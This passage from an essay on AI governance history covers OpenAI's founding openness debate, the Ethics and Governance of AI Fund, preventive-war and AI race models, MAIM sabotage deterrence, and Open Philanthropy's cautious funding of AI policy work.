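Musk also helped found OpenAI, which he co-chaired with Sam Altman. It started in December 2015 with $1 billion in pledges. In *OpenAI Announced*, Brockman and Sutskever (2015) promised that it would encourage its researchers to publish their work and would share any patents with the world. They wrote that AI should be an extension of individual human wills and "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely".

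The announcement gave little explanation for this beyond "the spirit of liberty". The founders said more in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, published the same day. Musk argued that if everyone had AI powers, no person or small group could have an AI superpower. Altman expected many AI systems to stop the occasional bad actor, much as most people together can restrain a few criminals. The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* (2015) presented the project as a way to prevent an "AI superpower takeover". Bostrom had asked what a singleton might do with its power, whereas OpenAI's founders hoped to stop anyone from getting that much power.

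Levy immediately asked whether OpenAI would also be giving its technology to a Dr. Evil. Musk called this an excellent question that the founders had debated quite a bit. A few days later, the blogger Scott Alexander developed the objection, pointing out that if a careful developer and a reckless one start from the same published research, the reckless one is likely to finish first because he doesn't stop to make his system safe. Openness could then increase the risk of accidents as well as misuse.

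Altman's argument depends on many defenders being able to contain one attacker. They may be able to contain email fraud, where each attempt does limited damage and they can learn from it, but they would not be able to contain a weapon that kills millions of people the first time someone uses it. Steinhardt's cyberattack scenario in the 2015 investigation was closer to the weapon, since a small group could prepare without anyone noticing. Distributing an AI widely also does not make it reliable. If nobody knows how to make it pursue the right goal, giving it to more people only creates more opportunities for an accident.

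Some copies of OpenAI's launch announcement include the word "safely" and others don't. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted it from OpenAI's website the day after the launch, and the copy on the Future of Life Institute's site also includes it. The version now on OpenAI's own site (OpenAI, 2015) has only "as possible" where it describes how widely AI should be distributed, as does the Kurzweil Library's quotation from the day of the launch, so it is hard to tell which wording came first. The difference matters because a promise to distribute AI only as widely as is safe would let OpenAI keep a dangerous system private.

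OpenAI's mission had changed more clearly by the time it had 60 full-time staff. The organization now aimed to distribute the *benefits* of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities, as widely and evenly as possible. It could do this while keeping the system away from terrorists. But then someone has to control the system and decide who receives the benefits, which brings back the concentration of power the founders had wanted to avoid.

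Brockman and Sutskever also wrote that it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could damage society if "built or used incorrectly". The phrase separates accidents from misuse, as Karnofsky's posts did five months later. The founders did more than Karnofsky to connect misuse with the question of how many people should have AI. Karnofsky wrote about the danger of powerful AI reaching the wrong people, while Musk proposed guarding against misuse by giving AI to as many people as possible. Open Philanthropy did not discuss the conflict between these views in its May 2016 account of the risks. Dewey discussed it only in 2017, when an audience member asked about open publication.

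### The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund

Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn, had also pledged money to OpenAI. In January 2017 he gave $10 million to a new fund with a very different starting point. Omidyar Network, the philanthropic investment firm of eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam, also committed $10 million, and the Knight Foundation, which supports journalism and the arts, committed $5 million. Two smaller donors brought the total to $27 million, almost four times what the Future of Life Institute had awarded in 2015.

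The funders began with the effects AI was already having on the news people saw, the loans they qualified for and the jobs they did. In Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard’s Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017), Joi Ito, the Media Lab's director, asked how to keep machines trained by people from perpetuating and amplifying human biases. Hoffman was concerned that the data and code behind important decisions were often largely invisible.

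Such harms do not fit easily into Karnofsky's categories, which were meant for global catastrophes. Suppose a bank trains a system on its past decisions, and the system learns to refuse the kinds of people the bank used to refuse unfairly. Nobody at the bank has to intend harm, and the system may work exactly as its engineers planned. One could call this an accident because the bank gave the system the wrong goal, but the bank may be satisfied with the system. The people who suffer are applicants who had no say in the design and cannot find out why they were refused. The fund's questions about accountability were meant for cases like this.

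MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M* announced the fund's first grants. The Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center would share $5.9 million for work on the media, criminal justice and autonomous vehicles, and seven other organisations would share the rest. AI Now in New York planned to study bias and data collection, including in healthcare, while Access Now in Brussels would help data protection authorities apply new European rules on people's right to an explanation. Researchers on these subjects had an advantage over anyone studying transformative AI, because they could examine existing systems and talk to the people affected. The fund's early announcements did not discuss AI far more capable than the systems of the day. They mentioned global governance but not military competition.

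The funders also wanted social scientists, philosophers, faith leaders and others to help shape AI, so that engineers and companies would not do it alone. *As Concern Grows, Another Philanthropy-Backed AI Watchdog Launches*, a commentary on the launch, noted that some of the biggest donors to this kind of work came from the technology industry. Musk, Tallinn and Moskovitz also came from that industry.

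Jonathan Zittrain, a co-founder of the Berkman Klein Center, thought the fund's subjects all involved reasoning and judgment moving away from people, which could separate big decisions from human understanding and accountability. Steinhardt had described much the same process in GiveWell's 2015 investigation, using the example of the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes amid automated trading. He feared that as such systems became more complex, people might lose the ability to understand them or intervene, and that this could amount to a loss of sovereignty if the systems took on executive roles in government or the economy. Open Philanthropy would still have given Steinhardt's concern a much higher priority, because a government that had lost control of its own decisions might threaten human welfare worldwide, while an unfair bank loan would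 not.

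## How were power shifts and races expected to do harm?

Karnofsky, in his sentence on racing, and Dewey, in his remarks on conflict, did not explain in much detail how these dangers would come about. Other scholars had already worked out a mechanism for each. A country may attack a rival now because it expects the rival to be far stronger later, and developers who compete to finish first may give up precautions they would rather keep. Both can happen even if everyone involved is rational and nobody wants a war or an accident.

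### Why a declining power might attack

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states ever fight. War is expensive, so there should always be a settlement that both sides would prefer. Fearon thought there were two convincing reasons why states might fail to reach it. To get a better deal, they may hide how strong or determined they are. Or they may agree completely about the present but be unable to trust each other to keep a deal in the future. He called the second reason a commitment problem and used it to explain preventive war.

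Suppose that countries A and B both claim an oilfield that earns $10 billion a year. Both value each year's income 10% less than the previous year's, so owning the field forever is worth $100 billion. A war would cost each side $10 billion, and the winner would keep the field. At present each has a 50% chance of winning, so a war is worth $40 billion to each (half of $100 billion, minus the $10 billion cost). If they split the income equally forever, each share is worth $50 billion, so both should prefer to split it.

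Now suppose everyone knows that A's chance of winning will rise to 80% next year and stay there. From then on, B could expect only $10 billion from a war, so A would have no reason to offer it more than that. Next year's $10 billion is worth $9 billion today. Even if A also gave B all of this year's income, another $10 billion, B would get only $19 billion from peace. It would get $40 billion from attacking at once, so it attacks. War is bad for A too, so A would gladly promise to keep splitting the income equally. But next year it would gain by breaking the promise, and no authority above the two countries could make it keep its word.

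In Fearon's general version, B attacks if δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)². Here p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning now and later, c is B's cost of war, and δ is the fraction of its value that a payment keeps if it is a year away. In the example, with c measured in years of oil income, the left side is 0.22 and the right side is 0.01. B would attack even if A's chances rose only from 50% to 57%. The formula holds only if war is cheap enough that B would still have some bargaining power next year. If war would cost B more than $40 billion, B would do better to take this year's income and accept its decline.

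B attacks because it dislikes the peace it would have to accept once A was stronger, not because it expects A to invade. Better communication would not help, since the two sides already understand each other perfectly. A might avoid the war by limiting the growth of its power or handing over some of the sources of its strength. Fearon thought preventive motives were common in history, and quoted the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between Europe's great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

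### An expected lead in AI

The decisive strategic advantage Bostrom described would be a much larger shift than the one in the oilfield example. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) considered how the United States might reassure rivals who feared that it would use such an advantage to end their independence. They found two reasons a promise might fail. A penalty large enough to make the United States keep its word today might look trivial once AI had made it far richer and stronger. The leaders who made the promise might also leave office, or change their minds when domination became possible. Public promises usually work because voters or other countries punish leaders who break them, but American voters might not mind if their leaders broke a promise to a foreign adversary and the country was better off as a result.

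Patell and Guest were more hopeful about cases where rivals are unsure what will happen. In the oilfield example, everyone knows that A will become stronger. In reality, a rival might doubt that AI could ever give a decisive advantage, that the United States would get it, or that the United States would abuse it. Some reassurance might then be enough to prevent an attack, even if it would not satisfy a government certain of all three.

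People disagree about how likely such an attack is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives several reasons for doubt. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not be able to destroy a rival's AI programme, and the two leading countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. But the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might take a similar risk if it could see a rival's AI improving explosively. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips also comes from Taiwan, which the two countries might already fight over.

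Nuclear weapons should discourage preventive war in two ways. They would make an attack far more harmful to the attacker than in the oilfield example. They also protect a country in decline, because a stronger rival still cannot conquer it without risking its own cities. This protection depends on second-strike forces, which are weapons that could survive a surprise attack and be used to retaliate. If AI helped a rival find hidden submarines and mobile launchers, a country might fear losing that protection and feel pressure to act first. Experts at workshops held by the research organisation RAND in 2017, the year of Dewey's talk, had a similar concern. According to Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018), they thought better sensors and faster analysis could convince countries that their nuclear forces were increasingly vulnerable.

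*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when the threat of retaliation deters a first strike. Let π be the chance that the strike destroys all the enemy's weapons, and D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't. Leaving aside the cost of the strike itself, attacking is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than D(1 − π)/π. The prize must be worth more than nine times the damage if the strike has a 10% chance of success, but only more than a ninth of the damage if it has a 90% chance. The paper argues that a race to artificial general intelligence lacks this deterrent, because the winner would dominate the loser completely and have no retaliation to fear.

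Fearon himself doubts that AI would bring such complete domination. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he pointed out that an attacker would have to find and destroy every submarine, launcher and hidden warhead at about the same time, without a rehearsal. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or smuggle weapons into the attacker's country in advance. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with America's, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, and Fearon did not think AI-driven economic growth would change this. He worried more that AI would help terrorists and other small groups obtain weapons of mass destruction.

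Fearon's argument gives strong reason to doubt that any AI whose limits we can estimate could carry out a disarming strike. But Rendall and colleagues warn that our guesses about a superintelligence might be no better than gorillas' guesses about how humans could defeat them. Fearon's argument is also less reassuring about mistaken fear. A government that wrongly believed its weapons were vulnerable might still be quick to fire them in a crisis, and he accepted that efforts to restore a weakened deterrent could bring dangerous arms races.

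### Deterrence by sabotage

If nobody can promise restraint after gaining a decisive lead, countries could try to stop one another from gaining it. AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, developed this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Any state that made an aggressive bid to dominate AI alone would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the project. If the threat worked, no state would make such a bid, so its rivals would not have to rely on a promise of restraint.

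The sabotage could begin secretly and escalate to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists precedents, including Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear weapons programme and American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme. But unlike the United States and China, neither Germany nor Iran could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

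*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND researcher's reply, argues that the threat isn't credible. Neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would probably be too unreliable to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which a government should attack. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, explained part of the difficulty in the Perry World House collection. Outsiders can estimate roughly how much computing power a country has, since advanced chips come from few suppliers and large data centres are hard to hide, but it is much harder to tell what the computers are doing or how efficient the algorithms are. Each side would also have reasons to mislead the other about its progress, which is Fearon's other cause of war. A government might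 therefore attack a harmless project or wait too long to stop a dangerous one.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defended the original argument that capable states would probably threaten to sabotage any project they saw as an imminent danger to their survival. They hoped that certain measures could make such threats more stable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a critic, agreed in *Refining MAIM* that states could not be expected to do nothing, but doubted that sabotage could stop a rival's progress. The critics have the better case on whether the policy would be stable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that if better security defeated covert sabotage and cyberattacks, only missile strikes would remain.

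Brundage suggested tying threats to safety and security standards that countries had already agreed on. Governments would then know better what would provoke an attack, but they would first have to agree on the standards and find ways to check that others were following them.

### How a race could weaken precautions

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, had modelled the danger in Karnofsky's sentence three years before he wrote it. In their model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each decides how careful to be. The model has five variables:

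- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
- µ is the importance of capability. If µ is high, a team gains little by cutting precautions.
- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety.
- e is the enmity between teams, from 0 if they do not care who wins to 1 if a rival's success is as bad to them as a disaster.

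A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team could gain by changing only its own choice.

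Suppose two teams have e = 1 and µ = 1, and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. In equilibrium they choose the same level of safety and each has a 50% chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by about one point. Winning is worth s, the chance that the team's AI will work, and losing is worth nothing. But in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, the cut makes a disaster one point more likely. The gain is therefore s points and the loss half a point. Teams benefit from cutting safety as long as s is above 0.5, so both end up at 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. The general formula is s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

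The chance of disaster can depend on whether the teams know each other's capabilities. Suppose the teams' capabilities are 0.8 and 0.5. If each team knows only its own capability, in equilibrium each sets its safety at half that figure. The stronger team chooses 0.4 and wins, with a 60% chance of disaster. If both capabilities are public, the stronger team sets its safety at 0.3, the size of its lead, because with any more the weaker team could overtake it by cutting its own precautions. The chance of disaster is then 70%. Public knowledge would be safer than private knowledge if the lead were large enough, and the average chance of disaster over all possible capabilities is two-thirds in both cases.

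The formulas give the following average chances of disaster for some other values.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (µ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In the model, lower enmity between teams always reduces the risk, as does making capability more important. Adding teams usually increases the risk, except when teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors. Most surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Whether they are better off knowing only their own capability or everyone's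 depends on the other variables.

Deterrence by sabotage requires countries to watch one another's progress closely, which in the model can make a narrow race more dangerous. But the teams in the basic model cannot make agreements, and real governments would need some knowledge of one another's work to check that the others were keeping an agreement.

These results depend on several assumptions, the most important being that safety and speed trade off directly. If precautions also made an AI more useful, or customers refused to buy an unsafe one, a team would gain less by cutting precautions. Another assumption is that the first AI decides everything, so a team that finishes second gets no later chance to compete. If several similar systems arrived at about the same time, winning would matter less, though more than one system could then cause a disaster. A third assumption is that the teams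 know exactly how much danger each cut creates. Real developers might underestimate the danger and take even fewer precautions, or they might learn from small accidents and take more.

Finally, the teams cannot stay out of the race. In a later model from RAND, the decision to accelerate is instead a trade-off between the expected benefits of being first and the perceived risks. Nobody has measured µ or e for real AI developers, so the percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. Still, the earlier model shows that careful developers could end up taking large risks simply because they expect others to do so.

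### Can talk of a race start one?

Enmity is a fixed number in the model, but people can increase it by what they say. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that, besides the risks of an actual race, describing AI development as a race could itself encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, and could make conflict more likely. They explored other ways of describing AI that might encourage cooperation. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) also argued that the story of an AI arms race was mistaken and created new dangers. By then Vladimir Putin had said that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and similar views had become common in other capitals.

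The obvious reply is that countries compete because of their circumstances rather than their rhetoric. In the oilfield example, B attacks although neither side has said anything hostile, and friendlier language would not make A's promise easier to believe. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise attribute the rivalry over AI to states' circumstances. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh partly conceded this, writing that race rhetoric also reflected real changes, such as companies' competition for a small pool of researchers and China's announced ambition to lead the world in AI.

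But leaders start a preventive war only if they believe that power is about to shift. A government can count a rival's tanks, but its beliefs about future AI depend heavily on what companies and experts tell it. This creates a dilemma for anyone trying to warn governments. Discussing a RAND paper on preventive attack in *Import AI 430*, Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the AI race would make war more likely if people believed in powerful AI. He noted that most people would think it crazy to keep policymakers in the dark, but he did not think that settled the matter. Dewey faced the same dilemma, because he thought that belief in transformative AI could be enough to start a race.

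In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence first, and President Trump has since declared that whoever wins AI wins. But Rendall and colleagues judged in 2026 that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, American leaders could provoke a race that they say has already begun. Their judgement is uncertain, because a government that was racing might try to hide it.

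### Competition and safety commitments in 2025 and 2026

AI companies' safety policies show more directly how competition affects precautions. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous abilities in its models. The new version allows the company to adjust its safety requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

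These conditions make the clause less alarming. If a dangerous system is already available, a similar one may add little danger. But if several companies reason this way, the least careful of them can lower the standard for all. The clause also resembles the race model, in which the leader's safety depends on how close its rival is, though OpenAI reserved the right to respond to a rival's release, not to mere progress.

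Anthropic, which Dario Amodei co-founded after advising Open Philanthropy, made a larger change in February 2026. In its original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, it had committed to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. The 2026 version no longer committed it to pause regardless of what other developers did. One of the company's reasons was that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. This is stronger evidence than OpenAI's clause, because Anthropic gave up an existing promise and cited competition as a reason. The change does not by itself show that Anthropic's safeguards became weaker in practice.

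Governments have used similar reasoning about regulation. Rendall and colleagues quote the Trump administration, which was determined to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the race with China. Brundage proposed that countries instead agree on minimum safety and security standards and develop ways to check each other's compliance, so that a developer could take precautions without fearing that its rivals would skip them.

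## Why was governance work funded more cautiously than technical work?

Countries can't agree on safety standards for AI without their governments, and in 2016 Karnofsky thought that government involvement would probably do more harm than good. He put misuse in the same top group of risks as accidents, but he hoped to offer substantial funding for technical research on accidents and warned that funding work on misuse could backfire. Dewey and Muehlhauser later gave other reasons for caution.

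### The fear of premature regulation

In his May 2016 post, Karnofsky wrote that regulating AI at that time would probably be unhelpful or even counterproductive. He thought existing AI systems did a lot of good and posed few risks, so slowing their development would do a lot of harm for little benefit. Regulation might also drive research abroad or underground.

Karnofsky thought that if Open Philanthropy paid people to think and talk about misuse, they would have an incentive to draw as much attention to it as possible, and that this attention might lead to bad laws. It could also harm technical work. He feared that AI researchers who opposed regulation would become hostile to any discussion of risk, and he wanted leading figures in the field to work on safety themselves.

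He had good reason to think 2016 was too early, because lawmakers would have had to define dangerous AI systems before anyone had built one. His worry about incentives is a weaker reason for treating governance and technical work differently. People who study accidents also benefit when accidents frighten the public, and the exaggerated press coverage he complained about concerned the risks of AI in general. Still, other experts can check a technical result far more easily than a prediction about how a dictator might use some future AI.

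Karnofsky also gave an argument against his own caution. AI risks had already received so much attention that premature regulation was a real possibility whatever Open Philanthropy did, and credible public analysis of whether and when governments should step in might lead to better decisions. He was interested in funding institutions to provide that analysis, even if they only made the case against regulation for the foreseeable future. His reasoning therefore favoured careful analysts over campaigners.

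The early regulation he feared did not arrive in the United States. According to a Lawfare article, the Biden administration was still asking seven leading AI companies for voluntary commitments in July 2023. This doesn't show whether he was right to worry, because the danger may never have been great, or the restraint of people like him may have helped avert it.

The argument still has influential supporters. Dean Ball, a co-author of President Trump's AI Action Plan, told Robert Wiblin that nobody can govern AI well without a better sense of what it will be like, and that the wrong rules could lock society into a bad arrangement. *Radical Optionality*, a proposal for governing transformative AI, also treats acting too early as a danger. But it points out that competent institutions take a long time to build, so a government that waits for certainty may start too late.

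### How work on accidents was supposed to help with misuse

Karnofsky thought technical research could also reduce misuse indirectly, because it might settle the disagreement about how serious accident risks were. If researchers found promising ways to prevent accidents, people could focus on misuse. The research would still be extremely valuable if it showed instead that accidents were a large and difficult problem.

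This is a good argument for doing some technical research, but it justifies delaying work on misuse only if the answer comes soon, and it has not. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a handbook chapter written after the release of ChatGPT, describe a persistent disagreement among funders and researchers about how hard it is to make powerful AI safe. Anyone who had waited for them to agree would have done nothing about misuse for years. Success in making AI safe would also make misuse more dangerous, because a dictator would benefit from a reliable AI system as much as anyone else.

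### A field with no academic home

In 2017 Dewey gave a more practical explanation. He admitted that Open Philanthropy was "not really sure how to build" the field of AI strategy, which studies what governments, companies and other influential actors should do as AI advances. He knew of no academic field whose members had both the political and historical knowledge a strategist would need and enough knowledge of machine learning to follow developers' forecasts. Open Philanthropy was therefore talking to think tanks, companies and government groups, and making a few experimental grants to see who would do good work.

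For technical research, Karnofsky knew where to find people to fund. Machine learning departments already employed people with the right skills, and a grant to a professor could also pay for students. Doctoral students already had much of the training they needed, so funding them made sense even if transformative AI came soon. Researchers could also start on the problems listed in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper by Amodei, Christiano and others. Karnofsky added a link to the paper to his post in June 2016.

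Technical proposals were also easier to judge, because it was much clearer who the experts were than it was in strategy. A panel of experts chose the winners of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition, and Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy would not have taken part if its own non-technical staff had needed to choose them.

But the contrast was less sharp than Dewey suggested. Political scientists such as Fearon had studied preventive war for decades, although few had thought about transformative AI. Few machine learning researchers had either. Dewey found Open Philanthropy's interests hard to explain even to them, and relied on long conversations with individual professors and students. Campos and Schiff note that the whole effort to reduce extreme AI risks began without specialised courses, university programmes or credentials, so funders had to back people who had no established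 way to show they were competent.

The lack of an academic home explains why Open Philanthropy was slow to find people to fund in governance, but it does not make the work less important. Karnofsky had argued that philanthropists were unusually good at helping new fields grow, so the missing field was also an opportunity. Dewey seems to have agreed. When an audience member suggested that strategic risks might be the biggest, he replied that he did not want people inventing strategies in a panic at the last minute. Since nobody knew what to do, he thought the answer was to develop experts who would work on the problem full-time.

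AI strategy was eventually taken up at GovAI, a research centre that developed within Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute rather than in an ordinary university department. GovAI now trains people as well as publishing research. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes the centre's founding premise, that AI would probably transform the world within decades, as having been speculative ten years earlier.

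### Grants that might do harm

In 2020, Muehlhauser, who came to lead Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance, gave a more precise reason for caution. He used "AI governance" to mean the norms, laws, policies and institutions that affect what AI does to society. In *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, he wrote that he often could not tell whether achieving a policy goal would have a positive or negative effect in the long run, a problem he called sign uncertainty.

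Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe, for example, might reduce catastrophic risks, or it might give an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI development might make politics more cooperative by speeding up economic growth, or it might leave too little time to make AI safe. When someone asked Dewey in 2017 about slowing AI down, he was similarly unsure that it would help, because researchers need fairly capable systems to do much of their work on safety. He also doubted that Open Philanthropy could slow it down.

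Muehlhauser used an example to show how much the risk of harm matters. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit and a 60% chance of achieving nothing. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, so each unit costs $25,000. A second $1 million grant has the same 40% chance of success, but a 40% chance of achieving nothing and a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm. Although this grant is twice as likely to do good as harm, its expected value is only (0.4 × 100) − (0.2 × 100) = 20 units, so each unit costs $50,000.

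The table extends his example to other chances of harm, keeping the chance of success at 40%.

| Chance of harm | Expected benefit | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 units | $25,000 |
| 10% | 30 units | $33,333 |
| 20% | 20 units | $50,000 |
| 30% | 10 units | $100,000 |
| 40% | 0 units | No expected benefit |

Muehlhauser had encountered uncertainty about whether a grant would do good or harm more often in governance than in technical work on AI alignment, though he did not think technical grants were free of it. Hits-based giving can accommodate many grants that achieve nothing, but far fewer that do harm, because the harm cancels out successes elsewhere. Open Philanthropy also wanted a minimum benefit per dollar, so it might reject a grant even if it expected the grant to do more good than harm.

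Extending the example shows why this favoured research. If a study could reveal in advance whether the riskier grant would do harm, Open Philanthropy would cancel the grant if the study showed that it would. This would raise the grant's expected value from 20 units to 40, so the study would be worth 20 units, as much as the original grant. Real studies rarely give such a clear answer, but even a partial one could be valuable.

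Training also has an advantage over advocacy, because someone who has spent years learning about AI policy can later support whichever goals turn out to be good, whereas a campaigner has to choose a goal at the start. Open Philanthropy therefore concentrated on research, scholarships, career advice and training for officials. It still supported some advocacy for goals it had come to think were beneficial, such as better methods for ensuring that advanced AI systems are reliable.

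Muehlhauser's favourite example of successful technology governance involved much less doubt about the goal, because policymakers did not need years of research to know that they should keep nuclear weapons away from terrorists. As the Soviet Union fell apart in 1991, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on nuclear proliferation. Its experts briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who introduced a law later that year to help former Soviet states secure and dismantle their weapons. By 2013 the resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

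AI researchers' opinions give some support to Muehlhauser's contrast between policy goals and technical work. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) found that researchers disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, but broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks should have a higher priority. However, researchers have an obvious reason to favour more research.

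Training and technical grants can also do harm. Campos and Schiff describe how Lightcone Infrastructure, an organisation that supports people working on AI risk, shut down one of its core programmes because of serious doubts about whether it had done more good than harm. The programme might have helped to speed up AI. They also recount the dispute over Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI, which Muehlhauser classed as partly governance and partly technical work. Critics argue that the money helped OpenAI succeed and so accelerated dangerous technology. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy some influence over OpenAI's approach to safety. If uncertainty about whether work would do more good than harm justified caution about lobbying for a law, it justified at least as much caution about funding an AI developer.

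### The 2023 policy ideas

Open Philanthropy tried to reduce the uncertainty by asking specialists which goals they favoured. It commissioned Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, which went to 229 people in October and November 2022 and received 107 responses. Among other things, it asked respondents how they would feel about funding for each of 53 possible goals. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November. One of the survey's authors later regretted the timing, because ChatGPT and the events that followed had created new opportunities to influence policy.

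Some of the old caution remained in February 2023, when Karnofsky advised governments to proceed carefully, partly because he thought they found it harder than companies to get rid of outdated rules (*How major governments can help with the most important century*).

Less than two months later, on 17 April, Muehlhauser published a list of policies he thought would probably reduce the risk of a catastrophe. In *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, Muehlhauser (2023) recalled his earlier doubts and wrote that much had changed. Most of his ideas concerned frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems, or the chips that developers need to train them:

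- **Chips and data centres:** require security features on advanced chips, track where the chips go, license large collections of them, and make sure that operators can shut down large data centres quickly in an emergency.
- **Frontier models:** license their development, control their export, protect them from theft, and require safety tests, including some by an independent auditor.
- **Research:** fund particular kinds of work on aligning, understanding and evaluating AI models, and fund better defences against theft.
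- **Developers' responsibilities:** let companies cooperate on safety without breaking antitrust law, require them to report certain incidents, and clarify their liability for harm.

This was very different from Karnofsky's view of regulation in 2016. Muehlhauser still thought the United States generally regulated too much. But he thought ambitious regulation was justified here because half the experts who answered a survey saw a reasonable chance that AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. He stressed that the opinions were his own, not Open Philanthropy's, and that any of the ideas might do more harm than good. He also disclosed that he was an unpaid member of Anthropic's board and owned no shares in the company.

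Several of the ideas would give a government information or powers it could use later. For instance, if officials know where the chips are, they can decide afterwards how strictly to control them. Muehlhauser thought it was more important to create the ability to slow AI down during the most dangerous period than to slow it down immediately.

He deliberately left out other policies, including subsidies for American chip manufacturing. He had weakly favoured these subsidies a year earlier, but now weakly expected them to do harm because they might bring transformative AI sooner. He added that more analysis could change his mind again. This reversal on a major policy, by a specialist who had worked on AI governance for years, is better evidence than his hypothetical grants that it is hard to tell whether governance work will help or harm.

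Experts agreed more readily about what AI companies should do. *New Survey* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reported overwhelming support among 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society for practices such as assessing a model's risks before release and letting outsiders audit it. This agreement reduced doubt about which practices to encourage, but it did not settle whether governments should require them.

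### Did caution cost too much time?

Muehlhauser's list is also evidence that Open Philanthropy waited too long. He wrote that many people had been asking him for policy ideas, but that as far as he knew, nobody had worked out any of the 12 in enough detail for a government to adopt it immediately. Karnofsky had called for more policy analysis seven years earlier. With more support, specialists might have had some detailed proposals ready when politicians became interested. Some of that work would have been wasted. But drafting a law does not commit anyone to passing it, so uncertainty about whether a policy would help or harm is a much weaker objection to drafting than to lobbying.

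Open Philanthropy also later regretted some of its slowness. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, the organization's chief executive, Berger (2024), listed hiring more aggressively for its work on global catastrophic risks among its lessons.

The best reply is that the slow work prepared people to act when the opportunity came. Muehlhauser later argued in *lukeprog's quick takes*, a collection of posts under his online name, that dozens of people working for years, mostly behind the scenes, had made most of the concrete progress on the worst AI risks. His examples included the network of government AI safety institutes, the European Union's draft code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies' own safety policies and export controls on chips. He wrote that public argument might be necessary but was only a small part of the work.

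This is a plausible defence of training people early, though Muehlhauser was judging a field he had helped to fund, and in 2023 he had seen both advantages and disadvantages in the export controls. It is less convincing as a defence of neglecting advocacy, because in the same posts he called the lack of political will the greatest barrier to action that would reduce the risks, and experts who work behind the scenes do little to create political will.

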